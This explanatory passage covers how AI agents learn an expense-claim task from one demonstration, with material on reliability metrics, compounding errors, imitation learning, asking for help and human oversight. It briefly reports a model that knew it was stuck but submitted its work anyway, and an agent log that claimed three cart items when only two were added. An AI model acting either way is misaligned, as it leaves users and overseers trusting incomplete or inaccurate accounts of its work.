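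The strongest model did very poorly without the rule and gained 70 points from the video, far more than the other models. The calculation predicts this pattern when information is missing, and the result is good evidence against the idea that stronger models will make all demonstrations unnecessary. It doesn't show how often real requests leave out something essential, because the researchers designed every task to leave something essential out.

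GPT-6 Astra did about as well with the written rule as with the video (the difference was three tasks). So it needs the information, and a recording is only one way to provide it. However, Liu and colleagues knew exactly which rule to write down, but the employee may not.

Models can also fail at a task when they know its rules. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the rules before acting, but completed only 57.7% of the corresponding attempts. It also followed some rules more readily than others. Each task had three versions with different rules, and the model solved 49% to 76% of tasks depending on the version, but only 38% under all three. In a number puzzle, the models followed a rule to get a high score far more often than a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. A company with common conventions will therefore get better results than one with unusual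 conventions, even if both record them equally well.

A stronger agent might also find the missing information itself. When the task was to merge conflicting records, all three models succeeded without being given the rule. They found a file of timestamps and kept the newest values, which happened to be what the rule required. Similarly, an agent that could search the employee's last twenty claims might work out her usual approver and the format of the reference code. She would then need to demonstrate only the habits that the portal doesn't record.

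## How errors add up over a long task

Most of the success rates given so far are averages over many tasks and attempts. If an agent files an employee's hotel claim correctly on Monday, she also needs to know whether it will do so again on Thursday.

Suppose two agents attempt ten kinds of claim, ten times each. One, the selective agent, always succeeds on six kinds and always fails on the other four. The other, the erratic agent, succeeds on six of its ten attempts at each kind.

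| Measure | Selective agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 60% | 97% |
| Success on all three attempts | 60% | 17% |

After a trial period, the employee could give the selective agent the six kinds of claim it handles and keep the other four for herself. She would have to check every claim from the erratic agent, because she couldn't predict from the kind of claim whether the agent would get it wrong.

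### Succeeding every time

Researchers call the measure in the last row pass^k. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, estimate it by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. For one task, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, and pass^k is its average over all tasks. For the erratic agent with k = 3, it is C(6, 3) / C(10, 3) = 20/120, or 17%. The similar-looking pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with more attempts while pass^k falls. GPT-5, running in an agent called Agent S3, solved about 78% of a set of desktop tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

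In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't depend on average success. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, they score the task (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The selective agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.04. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside the average. Their overall reliability score also covers how well an agent copes with disturbances and predicts its own failures. They tested 15 models, released over two years, on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

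The best evidence on office work comes from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They had each agent attempt 507 business workflows, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. A program then checked the records for wrong, missing or extra changes.

| Agent | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
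| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

The last three agents have nearly the same average but differ greatly in consistency. GPT-6 Astra is the closest of the three to the selective agent. If each of its attempts had succeeded independently with a probability of 58.3%, it would have completed only about one workflow in 50,000 on all 20 attempts. Its failures must therefore occur mostly on the same workflows.

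GPT-6 Astra was even more consistent on 50 desktop tasks in *cua-speedrun* (2026). Over five attempts at each, it solved 42 every time and six never, and the outcome varied on only two. On much harder programming tasks, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once in five attempts (47 against 36), but GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks all five times (15 against 9). Opus 5.5 would suit someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, while GPT-6 Astra would be better for a task that should be done only once, such as submitting an expense claim.

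An agent can get the same average score twice without being consistent on individual tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 interface tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also looked for the causes of inconsistency, using three attempts per task. Removing the randomness in how a model picks its words and actions helped two small models and hurt a third, and all three still failed some tasks that they had solved before. Clearer instructions helped more, raising the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved all three times from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61.2% to 67.3%. The researchers then gave the models a plan based on their earlier attempts at the same task. After two rounds, GPT-5 reached 65.1%, but Sonnet 4.6 fell to 66.2%.

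A demonstration resembles both of these aids because it adds information missing from the request and shows a plan that has worked. These results therefore suggest that a recording would make an agent more consistent. The benefit would probably be smaller, though, because the researchers used the grading program to clarify the instructions and to tell which earlier attempts had succeeded. *UI-Mate*'s doubling of strict success is an average, so it could come from either kind of agent in the first table.

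### The arithmetic of length

Long tasks are hard partly because an agent has more chances to go wrong. *Instruction Agent* gives the usual formula, in which the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of getting each step right:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If every step has the same chance p, this is pⁿ.

| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
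| 30, as in the taxi claim | 74% | 97% |
| 71 | 49% | 93% |
| 216, *UI-Mate*'s average with a demonstration | 11% | 81% |

An agent that gets 99 steps out of 100 right would fail about half of all 71-step tasks. Cutting its error rate to one step in a thousand would raise its success rate on those tasks from 49% to 93%, though the improvement would be hard to notice in any single step.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In practice, an agent that misreads a hotel invoice may enter the wrong total, date and number of nights on the same claim. If errors cluster like this, the same number of them affects fewer claims, so the formula overestimates the share of claims that contain an error.

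It also assumes that every error is final. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step goes permanently wrong is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this is 0.001, so repairing nine errors out of ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. The 71-step task again succeeds 93% of the time.

Some errors can't be undone, such as sending a confidential receipt to the wrong person. Others can be fixed but are easy to miss. Li and colleagues found that in many failed attempts, the agent made valid changes to the records and finished without any error message to alert it. Filing a hotel bill under "taxi" would probably trigger no error message either.

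In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recover from a mistake. They took an agent's own successful attempts and kept only those that succeeded on every replay of the same actions. They stopped each one partway, pushed the agent off course with unhelpful actions, and let it try to recover. Then they replayed the rest of the original actions to see whether the task still succeeded. A matching screenshot would have been weaker evidence of recovery, because a mistake can change a setting or file without changing the screen.

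Agents that carried on with the task seldom returned to where they had been. When the researchers told them to go back and showed them the screen they should return to, their recovery rate rose more than tenfold. The agents evidently had some ability to recover but didn't use it without a prompt. But a clumsy attempt to recover could make things worse.

In a separate test on tasks that one agent had failed, Bang and colleagues restored the computer exactly to an earlier moment and let the agent continue from there. The agent succeeded more often when it continued from just before the mistake than when it restarted the whole task, especially when it had only a few attempts. This is an upper limit on what recovery could achieve, since an agent in a real expense portal has to find its own way back. The employee's recording could help by showing what the screen should look like, as long as the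 agent allows for the different amount and category.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

When an agent learns by copying, one mistake can also make the next more likely. The demonstrator's recordings only show what to do on the screens she reached, and a mistake can take the agent to a screen she never reached. Another mistake there takes it even further from the screens in the recordings.

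Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a learner has an average error rate of ε in the situations that the demonstrator encounters, and a task has T steps. The chance that the learner leaves the demonstrated path at some point is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may get every remaining step wrong, which is at most T mistakes. Multiplying the two gives the bound

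J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of an attempt and each step costs between 0 and 1. The extra cost can therefore grow with the square of the length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the quadratic growth is real for some problems and not just a weakness of the proof.

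At an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent whose mistakes don't affect later steps makes an average of 0.07 mistakes in 71 steps and 0.14 in 142. An agent that gets everything wrong after its first mistake averages 2.5 wrong steps in 71 and 9.7 in 142, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. Both agents have the same chance of a flawless attempt, which is 93% for 71 steps. Copying makes the flawed attempts worse, because the agent is less likely to recover and more likely to do something harmful.

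A learner that tends to repeat its previous action can easily start such a run of mistakes. In a driving example from *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, a learner that brakes once by mistake brakes again because it has just braked.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is to collect the demonstrator's corrections in the situations that the learner actually reaches:

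1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches itself. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. But u can be as large as T if a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, and the advantage then disappears because the extra cost can grow with T².

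The researchers tested this on two video games. In a kart race on a track with no barriers, a policy trained only on a person's driving didn't improve with more laps of data. The laps were much alike and contained almost nothing about how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of training of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of what to do there. With DAgger, the expert supplied the right action when the policy got stuck, and the policy learned to get free.

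For the expense portal, the agent would similarly fill in some claims without submitting them. The employee would then correct it on the screens where it went wrong and add those corrections to the skill.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that plain copying can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Ross and Bagnell added up the error rates of individual steps, which gave their bound its first factor of T. Foster and colleagues instead bounded the chance that the learner departs from the demonstrator at any point in an attempt. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, this chance shrinks with more demonstrations and need not increase with the length of the task.

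If that chance is δ, the extra cost is at most Tδ, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. If only success on the whole task matters, the extra cost is at most δ, however long the task is. The result applies to training with the logarithmic loss, the −log π that Duan and colleagues' exercise uses. It also requires that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and that this policy doesn't become harder to learn as tasks get longer. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions and without further assumptions about the policies, methods like DAgger can't improve on plain copying in the worst case.

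This fits the finding in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that plain copying does very well on the usual test problems, which are simple and let the learner copy the demonstrator fully. But when the learner can't copy the demonstrator in every situation, for instance because a robot's hand can't move like a person's, it must make some mistakes. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that the learner then has to interact with its environment to find out which mistakes do serious harm.

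A pretrained language model with one clean recording meets few of the assumptions on either side:

| Assumption | Does it fit the employee's agent? |
|---|---|
| The learner knows only the demonstrated situations, which allows the quadratic worst case | Mostly not. It has probably met many other forms, menus and error messages. |
| The learner can copy the demonstrator everywhere | Only in part. She may choose an approver using knowledge that never appears on the screen. |
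| There are many demonstrations, and training fits the policy to them | No. It has one, and its weights don't change. |
| The test resembles the demonstrations | Only for another taxi claim. |

So neither result predicts how often the agent will file a hotel claim correctly, but the first row is a good reason to doubt that its errors will multiply as fast as the kart's. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it without having seen the employee do so, although *UI-Mate* mentions that examples of recovery are scarce in the data used to train such agents. The risk is greater when the right fix depends on the company. If the portal rejects a claim because of its reference code, the agent has no recorded step to follow and may change the wrong field based on what it knows about other companies.

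### Checking every step

An agent can also limit how much errors add up by checking its work as it goes. *Instruction Agent*, published by a Microsoft team in September 2025, does this while strictly following a single demonstration. As in ShowUI-Aloha, a model (here OpenAI's GPT-4o) turns each recorded action into a written instruction with its expected effect. The agent carries out these instructions in order instead of making its own plan.

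After a step, a verifier (also GPT-4o) compares the screens before and after and decides whether the step worked. If it didn't, a backtracker plans a way back to the earlier screen, perhaps by closing a pop-up or pressing the browser's Back button, and the agent tries the step again. After a few failed attempts to recover, the system stops or asks a person for help.

The team tested the system on 20 desktop tasks, drawn at random from the 130 of OSWorld's 369 tasks that three leading agents had all failed. People recorded a demonstration of each task, and the agent then had to do exactly the same task.

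| Version | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 12 (60%) |
| Without the backtracker | 9 (45%) |
| Without the verifier or the backtracker | 8 (40%) |

Following the written steps accounts for most of the success, since the agent completed eight tasks without any checking. The verifier alone added one task, and the backtracker added three more. This makes sense, because noticing a mistake helps only if the agent can correct it. However, differences of one to three tasks could easily be due to chance. Only five tasks needed a retry, and the agent had to restore an earlier state in only two.

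The other three agents scored zero on these tasks only because the team had picked tasks those agents had failed. As with *UI-Mate*'s desktop tasks, some of those failures were probably bad luck.

Like replay, strict following would enter 84 dollars on the hotel claim, and the verifier would not catch the error, because it checks only whether a step had its intended effect. In the one full log the team published, the system doesn't verify typed text. The amount on an expense claim is typed text, so the employee would want the finished form checked against the receipt.

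### Whether to demonstrate a mistake

If clean demonstrations never show how to recover from a mistake, the employee could make one on purpose. For example, she could pick "hotel" for her taxi fare, notice the error, then go back and choose "taxi". The kart and Mario experiments support this idea, since both policies failed in situations that their experts were too skilled to get into.

That evidence applies only partly to a language-model agent, because those policies learned everything from the demonstrations, while the agent already knows how to change a menu choice. The corrections in DAgger also began from the learner's own mistakes, which the employee may not think to make.

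A staged mistake also causes the same problems as any other detour. A system that replays or strictly follows the recording would choose the wrong category and then correct it on every claim, and a model that summarises the recording could treat the detour as a company rule.

The nearest evidence for language-model agents comes from an experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues that used plans based on both failed and successful attempts. The plans helped GPT-5 but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers didn't test the effect of the failed attempts separately. Nobody appears to have compared a clean recording with one that includes a mistake and its repair. Bang and colleagues' method would suit this comparison. Researchers could give an agent one recording or the other, push it off course, and count how often it recovers from the demonstrated mistake and from different ones.

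Until someone does this, the safest choice is to record the normal procedure cleanly and show any repair separately, with a spoken label such as "this is how to withdraw a claim if the receipt is wrong". The system can then store the repair as a branch instead of a regular step. Showing a repair is worthwhile only if the agent couldn't work it out from the screen, such as withdrawing a claim by writing to the finance office.

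## Knowing when to stop and ask

An agent that runs into trouble on the hotel claim can ask the employee instead of guessing. How much asking helps depends on what the agent doesn't know. It may be unsure what she meant, what to do in a situation her recording doesn't cover, or whether its last action worked.

| What the agent doesn't know | Example | A question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
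| What the user meant | She asks for "the hotel bill", but her downloads folder holds two invoices from that hotel | "Do you want to claim the invoice for 612 dollars or the one for 95?" |
| What to do in a new situation | The form asks for proof of approval, which the taxi claim didn't need | "Who approves a claim of this size, and how do you ask them?" |
| Whether the last action worked | The page went blank after the agent pressed Submit | "Have you had an email confirming the claim?" |

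Only the employee can say which invoice she meant. She can probably explain the approval too, but the answer might also be in the travel guidelines or one of her earlier claims. The portal's list of claims usually shows whether a submission went through, so the agent or a run-time verifier should check it before interrupting her.

If the agent confuses these problems and takes the blank page as a sign that it misunderstood the procedure, it may fill in the form again and claim 612 dollars twice.

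### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the employee needs 30 minutes to sort out a wrong claim and 3 minutes to answer a question. If the agent has a probability p of being right without help, guessing takes up an average of 30 × (1 − p) minutes of her time. This is more than 3 minutes when p is below 0.9, so the agent should then ask. If she is in a meeting and the interruption takes up 15 minutes of her time, the threshold falls to 0.5.

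*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses a fuller version of this calculation for a robot that has just failed at an action and may be wrong about the reason. It allows for mistaken or unhelpful answers. As the penalty for asking rose from 1 to 3 to 6 units, the threshold fell from 0.82 to 0.59 to 0.24, and at 10 units the robot should never ask. The relevant probability is the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that usually can't diagnose the failure should still ask, even if a better system could diagnose it.

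An agent needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. It could use the model's confidence, but this works only if the model is less confident when it is mistaken. Researchers have also tried comparing several models of the demonstrator and checking the model's confidence against known answers.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each of which assigns a probability to every action she might take next. The imitator uses Bayes' rule to weight the models by how well they predicted her past actions, and sets aside the implausible ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. These probabilities often add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that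 the imitator asks the demonstrator instead of acting.

Suppose two models remain plausible when the agent reaches the end of the form.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Save draft | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ask | – | – | 0.3 |

In symbols, the probability of asking is

P(ask) = 1 − Σₐ min π(a),

where the minimum is over the plausible models π and the sum is over the actions a. When the imitator asks, the employee chooses the action herself, and her choice is new evidence about which model is right.

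The imitator asks because its models' predictions differ, not because the employee is unpredictable. If both models gave "submit" a probability of 0.9 and "save draft" 0.1, the imitator would never ask. It would submit 90% of the time, as both models predict the employee would.

A number called α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Of the three approver rules from earlier, suppose "the claimant's manager" has a weight of 0.6, and "always Dana" and "Dana under 100 dollars, the finance office above" have 0.2 each. The ratios are then 1, 0.25 and 0.2. With α at 0.1, all three rules stay. Two of them give Dana a probability of 1 for the hotel claim and the other gives Dana 0, so every approver has a minimum probability of zero and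 the imitator always asks. With α at 0.3, only the manager rule stays, and the imitator enters Dana without asking, although there is a 20% chance that this is wrong.

The guarantees assume that the true model of the demonstrator is on the list and that α is smaller than w, the true model's starting weight. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model then has a probability of at least 1 − α/w of always remaining among the plausible ones. As long as it does, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it won't delete a colleague's claim by itself if she never would.

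They also proved that the questions become rarer. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected total of the cubes is limited:

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

An imitator that kept asking 10% of the time forever would exceed any such limit, so the rate of asking must eventually fall, though it may never reach zero. Another theorem limits the probability of any event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. It assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever takes it. Unlike earlier theory of imitation learning, including the work on DAgger, these results don't assume that the learner can start again after a mistake. This suits the expense portal, where nobody can reset the company's accounts after a bad claim.

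However, the limit on questions is extremely high. If the true model starts with a weight of one in a thousand, keeping it on the list with 99% probability requires an α of 0.00001. With only two possible actions, the limit is then about 5 × 10¹⁹. This is a worst case, and the imitator can ask far fewer questions in practice. In a toy example, it learned to recommend restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models. It asked roughly 487 questions in 32,768 steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

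The questions would be most noticeable early on, when an employee has just recorded her first claim and many models still fit what she did. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator take several steps before the imitator starts. This helps most when her actions rule out many models. If each action ruled out half the models, ten actions would reduce a thousand models to about one. But more taxi claims of her own wouldn't distinguish between the possible approver rules.

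A language-model agent doesn't keep an explicit list of demonstrator models. A developer could approximate one by having the agent write several procedures that fit the recording and ask the employee wherever the procedures differ. The weakness is that the correct procedure may not be among them. If none includes the 500-dollar rule, they will all include pressing Submit, and the agent won't ask.

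### Checking confidence against known answers

In 2023, a robotics team took a different approach with a system called KnowNo. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. It works in four steps:

1. Collect N example situations (Ren and colleagues used 400). In each, a language model writes four possible next actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence. A person marks the right one.
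2. Score each situation as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

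With 400 examples and an ε of 0.15, q is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.2 to stay. If the model gives Dana 0.7 and the finance office 0.25, both stay and the agent asks. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, only Dana stays and the agent goes ahead.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new situation's score among those of the 400 examples. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 possible positions. It therefore has a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of being among the lowest 341, in which case the set contains the right option. The robot then succeeds at least 85% of the time, provided the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the action. Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter so that, with 99% probability, the guarantee would hold for the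 particular examples they had collected.

The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. In a kitchen test, GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards the options labelled D and E. The system still chose a correct plan 87% of the time, but it had to ask in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used a better model.

For tasks with several steps, the system scores each example by the model's lowest confidence in a correct option at any step. In a test where a robot sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, it completed 74% of trials with help and 38% without. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

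This guarantee is hard to obtain for a task the employee has just taught, because she has one recording rather than 400 labelled situations, and labelling took the researchers between an hour and a half and four hours. The developer could use situations from other office tasks, but then the argument about ranks may fail. Suppose ordinary office knowledge was nearly always enough for those tasks, so the model usually gave the right option high confidence and the threshold came out at 0.6. At the employee's company, the model might give Dana a confidence of 0.95 and the finance office 0.03 when the finance office is right. Only Dana would pass the threshold, so the agent would enter the wrong approver without asking.

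A better source would be situations from many tasks, each of which a person had taught once. If the employee's task were effectively a random draw from the same collection, the guarantee would apply, but only on average across all tasks. An agent could meet an 85% target by always succeeding in companies with common rules and usually failing in companies with unusual ones.

### How often agents ask the right question

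Recent experiments measure two kinds of mistake: failing to ask for information the agent needs, and taking up the user's time with needless questions. In nearly all of these experiments, another language model simulates the user.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agents could infer some details, such as which restaurant was the usual one, from a history of 3,051 past events. They could learn others, such as the number of guests, only by asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 database and programming tasks. It tested older models, from around the beginning of 2026.

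| Experiment | Necessary details the agents never asked for | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, phone tasks | 56–89% | 23–40% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks | 39–86% | 45–64% |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming tasks | 64–77% | 44–74% |

In the phone tasks, Claude Opus 5 asked for the largest share of the necessary details of any model tested. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but got everything right, including the user's particular choices, in only 47.7% of tasks.

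On the database tasks, the models completed 86% to 91% within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. *LHAW* (2026) also found differences between model families. In trials where the agent asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked too much 38% of the time, and the Gemini models asked too little 31% of the time.

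The missing 500-dollar rule most resembles a condition in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) in which the researchers left out a task's constraints. Across the benchmark, they ran 48 office and programming tasks a total of 20,160 times. Without the constraints, agents finished 77.5% of the time but complied with the unstated constraints in only 4.7% of runs, and they never did both in the same run. When the researchers left out the goal instead, agents often failed to finish. The employee's company would also judge an agent by rules that nobody gave it, even though that may seem unfair.

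Huang and colleagues then estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every agent that asked had received full information. With a missing goal, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. With missing constraints, it would have risen only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked. An agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists. How often agents asked also depended on the software that manages the model's input and tools. Agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks with three such programs, and in 26.6% with a fourth.

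Making agents ask more doesn't necessarily help. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users with different backgrounds rephrase 74 web tasks. Nine models asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the rephrased tasks fell from 0.434 to 0.421. Most of the errors in the main experiment had another cause, since in 60% of the cases that lost points, the agents had acted on what the user asked for and still got it wrong.

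Ning and colleagues had more success with a separate clarification phase. Agents found more of the missing details and completed more tasks, but they also asked more needless questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of missing details it found. The trained model missed fewer details and asked fewer needless questions, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to ask questions did so for 85.6% of vague written instructions and made the right choice about whether to ask on 84% of all instructions. Recognizing a vague instruction is easier than noticing a missing detail halfway through a form.

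All these figures are less certain because they come from tests with simulated users. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with 451 people, which found that simulated users were wordier and more polite, and made more complete first requests. A real employee may leave out more and answer less patiently.

### Asking once, at teaching time

An agent that asks too many questions may save no work. If filing a claim takes the employee two minutes and answering each question takes her one, two questions take as long as filing the claim herself. KnowNo's robot asked for help in nearly every trial of the food-sorting test. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites warnings from long-standing research on how people work with machines that frequent requests for confirmation make people trust the machine too readily and stop paying attention to its alerts. The employee might then approve a wrong claim because she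 has clicked "yes" forty times before.

An agent can make each question less disruptive. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent keeps working on other parts of the task while it waits for an answer, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. For example, an agent could attach the hotel's invoice while it waits to hear about the approver. But the employee still has to answer any remaining questions.

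The agent can ask most of its questions once, just after the recording, and save the answers in the skill. Five one-minute questions take five minutes of the demonstrator's time, or six seconds per claim over fifty claims, whereas one such question during every claim would take fifty minutes.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Its 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps required an agent to clarify a request, report that it was impossible or get approval. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8% of them when it had to ask during the task, and in 78.1% when it had all the answers in advance. In the first case, the agent also had to ask every necessary question to succeed, so the difference somewhat exaggerates the benefit of having the answers. More importantly, the researchers knew which answers each task would need, whereas an agent that has just watched a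 taxi claim has to work out what to ask.

It is difficult for an agent to know what to ask before it starts work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, it asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. An agent with a recording has an advantage because it has seen the portal. But it hasn't seen the hotel form, so it can't ask about the field for nights.

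*Grounding Task Assistance with Multimodal Cues from a Single Demonstration* (2025) is the closest direct test of asking questions after a single demonstration. GPT-4o asked users about their preferences, but the answers gave no significant advantage over the demonstration alone. GPT-4o is an old model, and better questions might have helped. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies questions that an agent asks before starting a programming task, argues that a good question must concern something that affects success and that the user can answer. For example, a user can't answer "What happens if the finance office rejects a claim?" if the office has never rejected one of hers.

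These results favour asking about rules at teaching time and leaving the details of each claim for later. Those details, such as which invoice she means and whether the portal accepted it, depend on events that haven't happened yet. At teaching time, the agent can ask, "If your colleague who reports to Omar claimed 612 dollars, who would approve it?" The answer would show which of the three approver rules applies. It can also ask, "Is there an amount above which you do something differently?" This could reveal the 500-dollar rule even though nothing in the recording suggests it, which makes up for the agents' tendency not to ask about constraints they don't suspect.

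The employee can also question the agent. *ShowTellArena* (Garg, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) includes quizzes for agents that have just received a narrated demonstration. In one lesson, staff may refund up to £50 themselves for items returned within 30 days, and damaged items are an exception. The quiz includes questions about a refund of exactly £50 and a cracked item that arrived more than 30 days ago.

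In a pilot with 28 such tasks, OpenAI's Codex recorder averaged 55.4%. Claude's averaged 16.7%, mainly because only 12 of its 56 attempts produced a graded quiz. The researchers make a competing product, which scored 83.8%, and they warn against treating the pilot as a ranking because the grading and the choice of attempts were uneven. Although a correct answer doesn't prove the agent can carry out the procedure, a wrong one shows the employee what to correct before the agent files anything. In *UI-Mate*, she can revise the inferred steps directly, and the system stores her changes separately so the model's output doesn't overwrite them.

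Even good questions may not be enough, because people often discover a rule's limits only when they see it applied. In *ValiAssist* (2026), instructors corrected AI-written feedback on a student's program, and the system turned their corrections into general criteria. The instructors repeatedly tried these criteria on new submissions and revised the criteria after seeing the results. The employee could do the same with DAgger-style practice claims, using old receipts that differ in amount, category and claimant. The agent could ask wherever it was unsure.

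## When an agent taught once can be left to work alone

After the agent completes several practice claims correctly, the employee will want to stop checking every form. Her trust is warranted if evidence supports it for specific tasks, conditions and stakes. "The agent is good at expenses" is too vague to test. A better statement is that this version of the agent can submit her own taxi claims of up to 100 dollars, with a receipt, on the current version of the portal. Evidence for that statement wouldn't justify letting the agent file her hotel bill unchecked.

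The argument for supervising the agent less has four premises:

1. The skill correctly describes what she wants.
2. The agent carries out the skill consistently in the cases it will meet.
3. It notices cases that the skill doesn't cover.
4. The failures it misses are small or reversible.
5. Therefore, she can stop checking each claim.

A skill made from one recording is unlikely to fully satisfy all four premises, but strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, an agent that often picks the wrong category does little damage if it can only save drafts.

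### Finding mistakes in a readable skill

The employee can open the skill and read it, which she couldn't do with a neural network's weights. But people often miss mistakes in what an agent shows them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it works.

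In the first study, participants worked with the agent on tasks that sometimes caused errors. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participant and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect a set of recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the cart held only two.

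In the second study, participants used different summaries to judge whether a finished answer was correct. They found the most errors with a summary of the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. This suggests that people reviewing a skill will also miss errors, because a skill is mostly a description of a reasonable-looking process.

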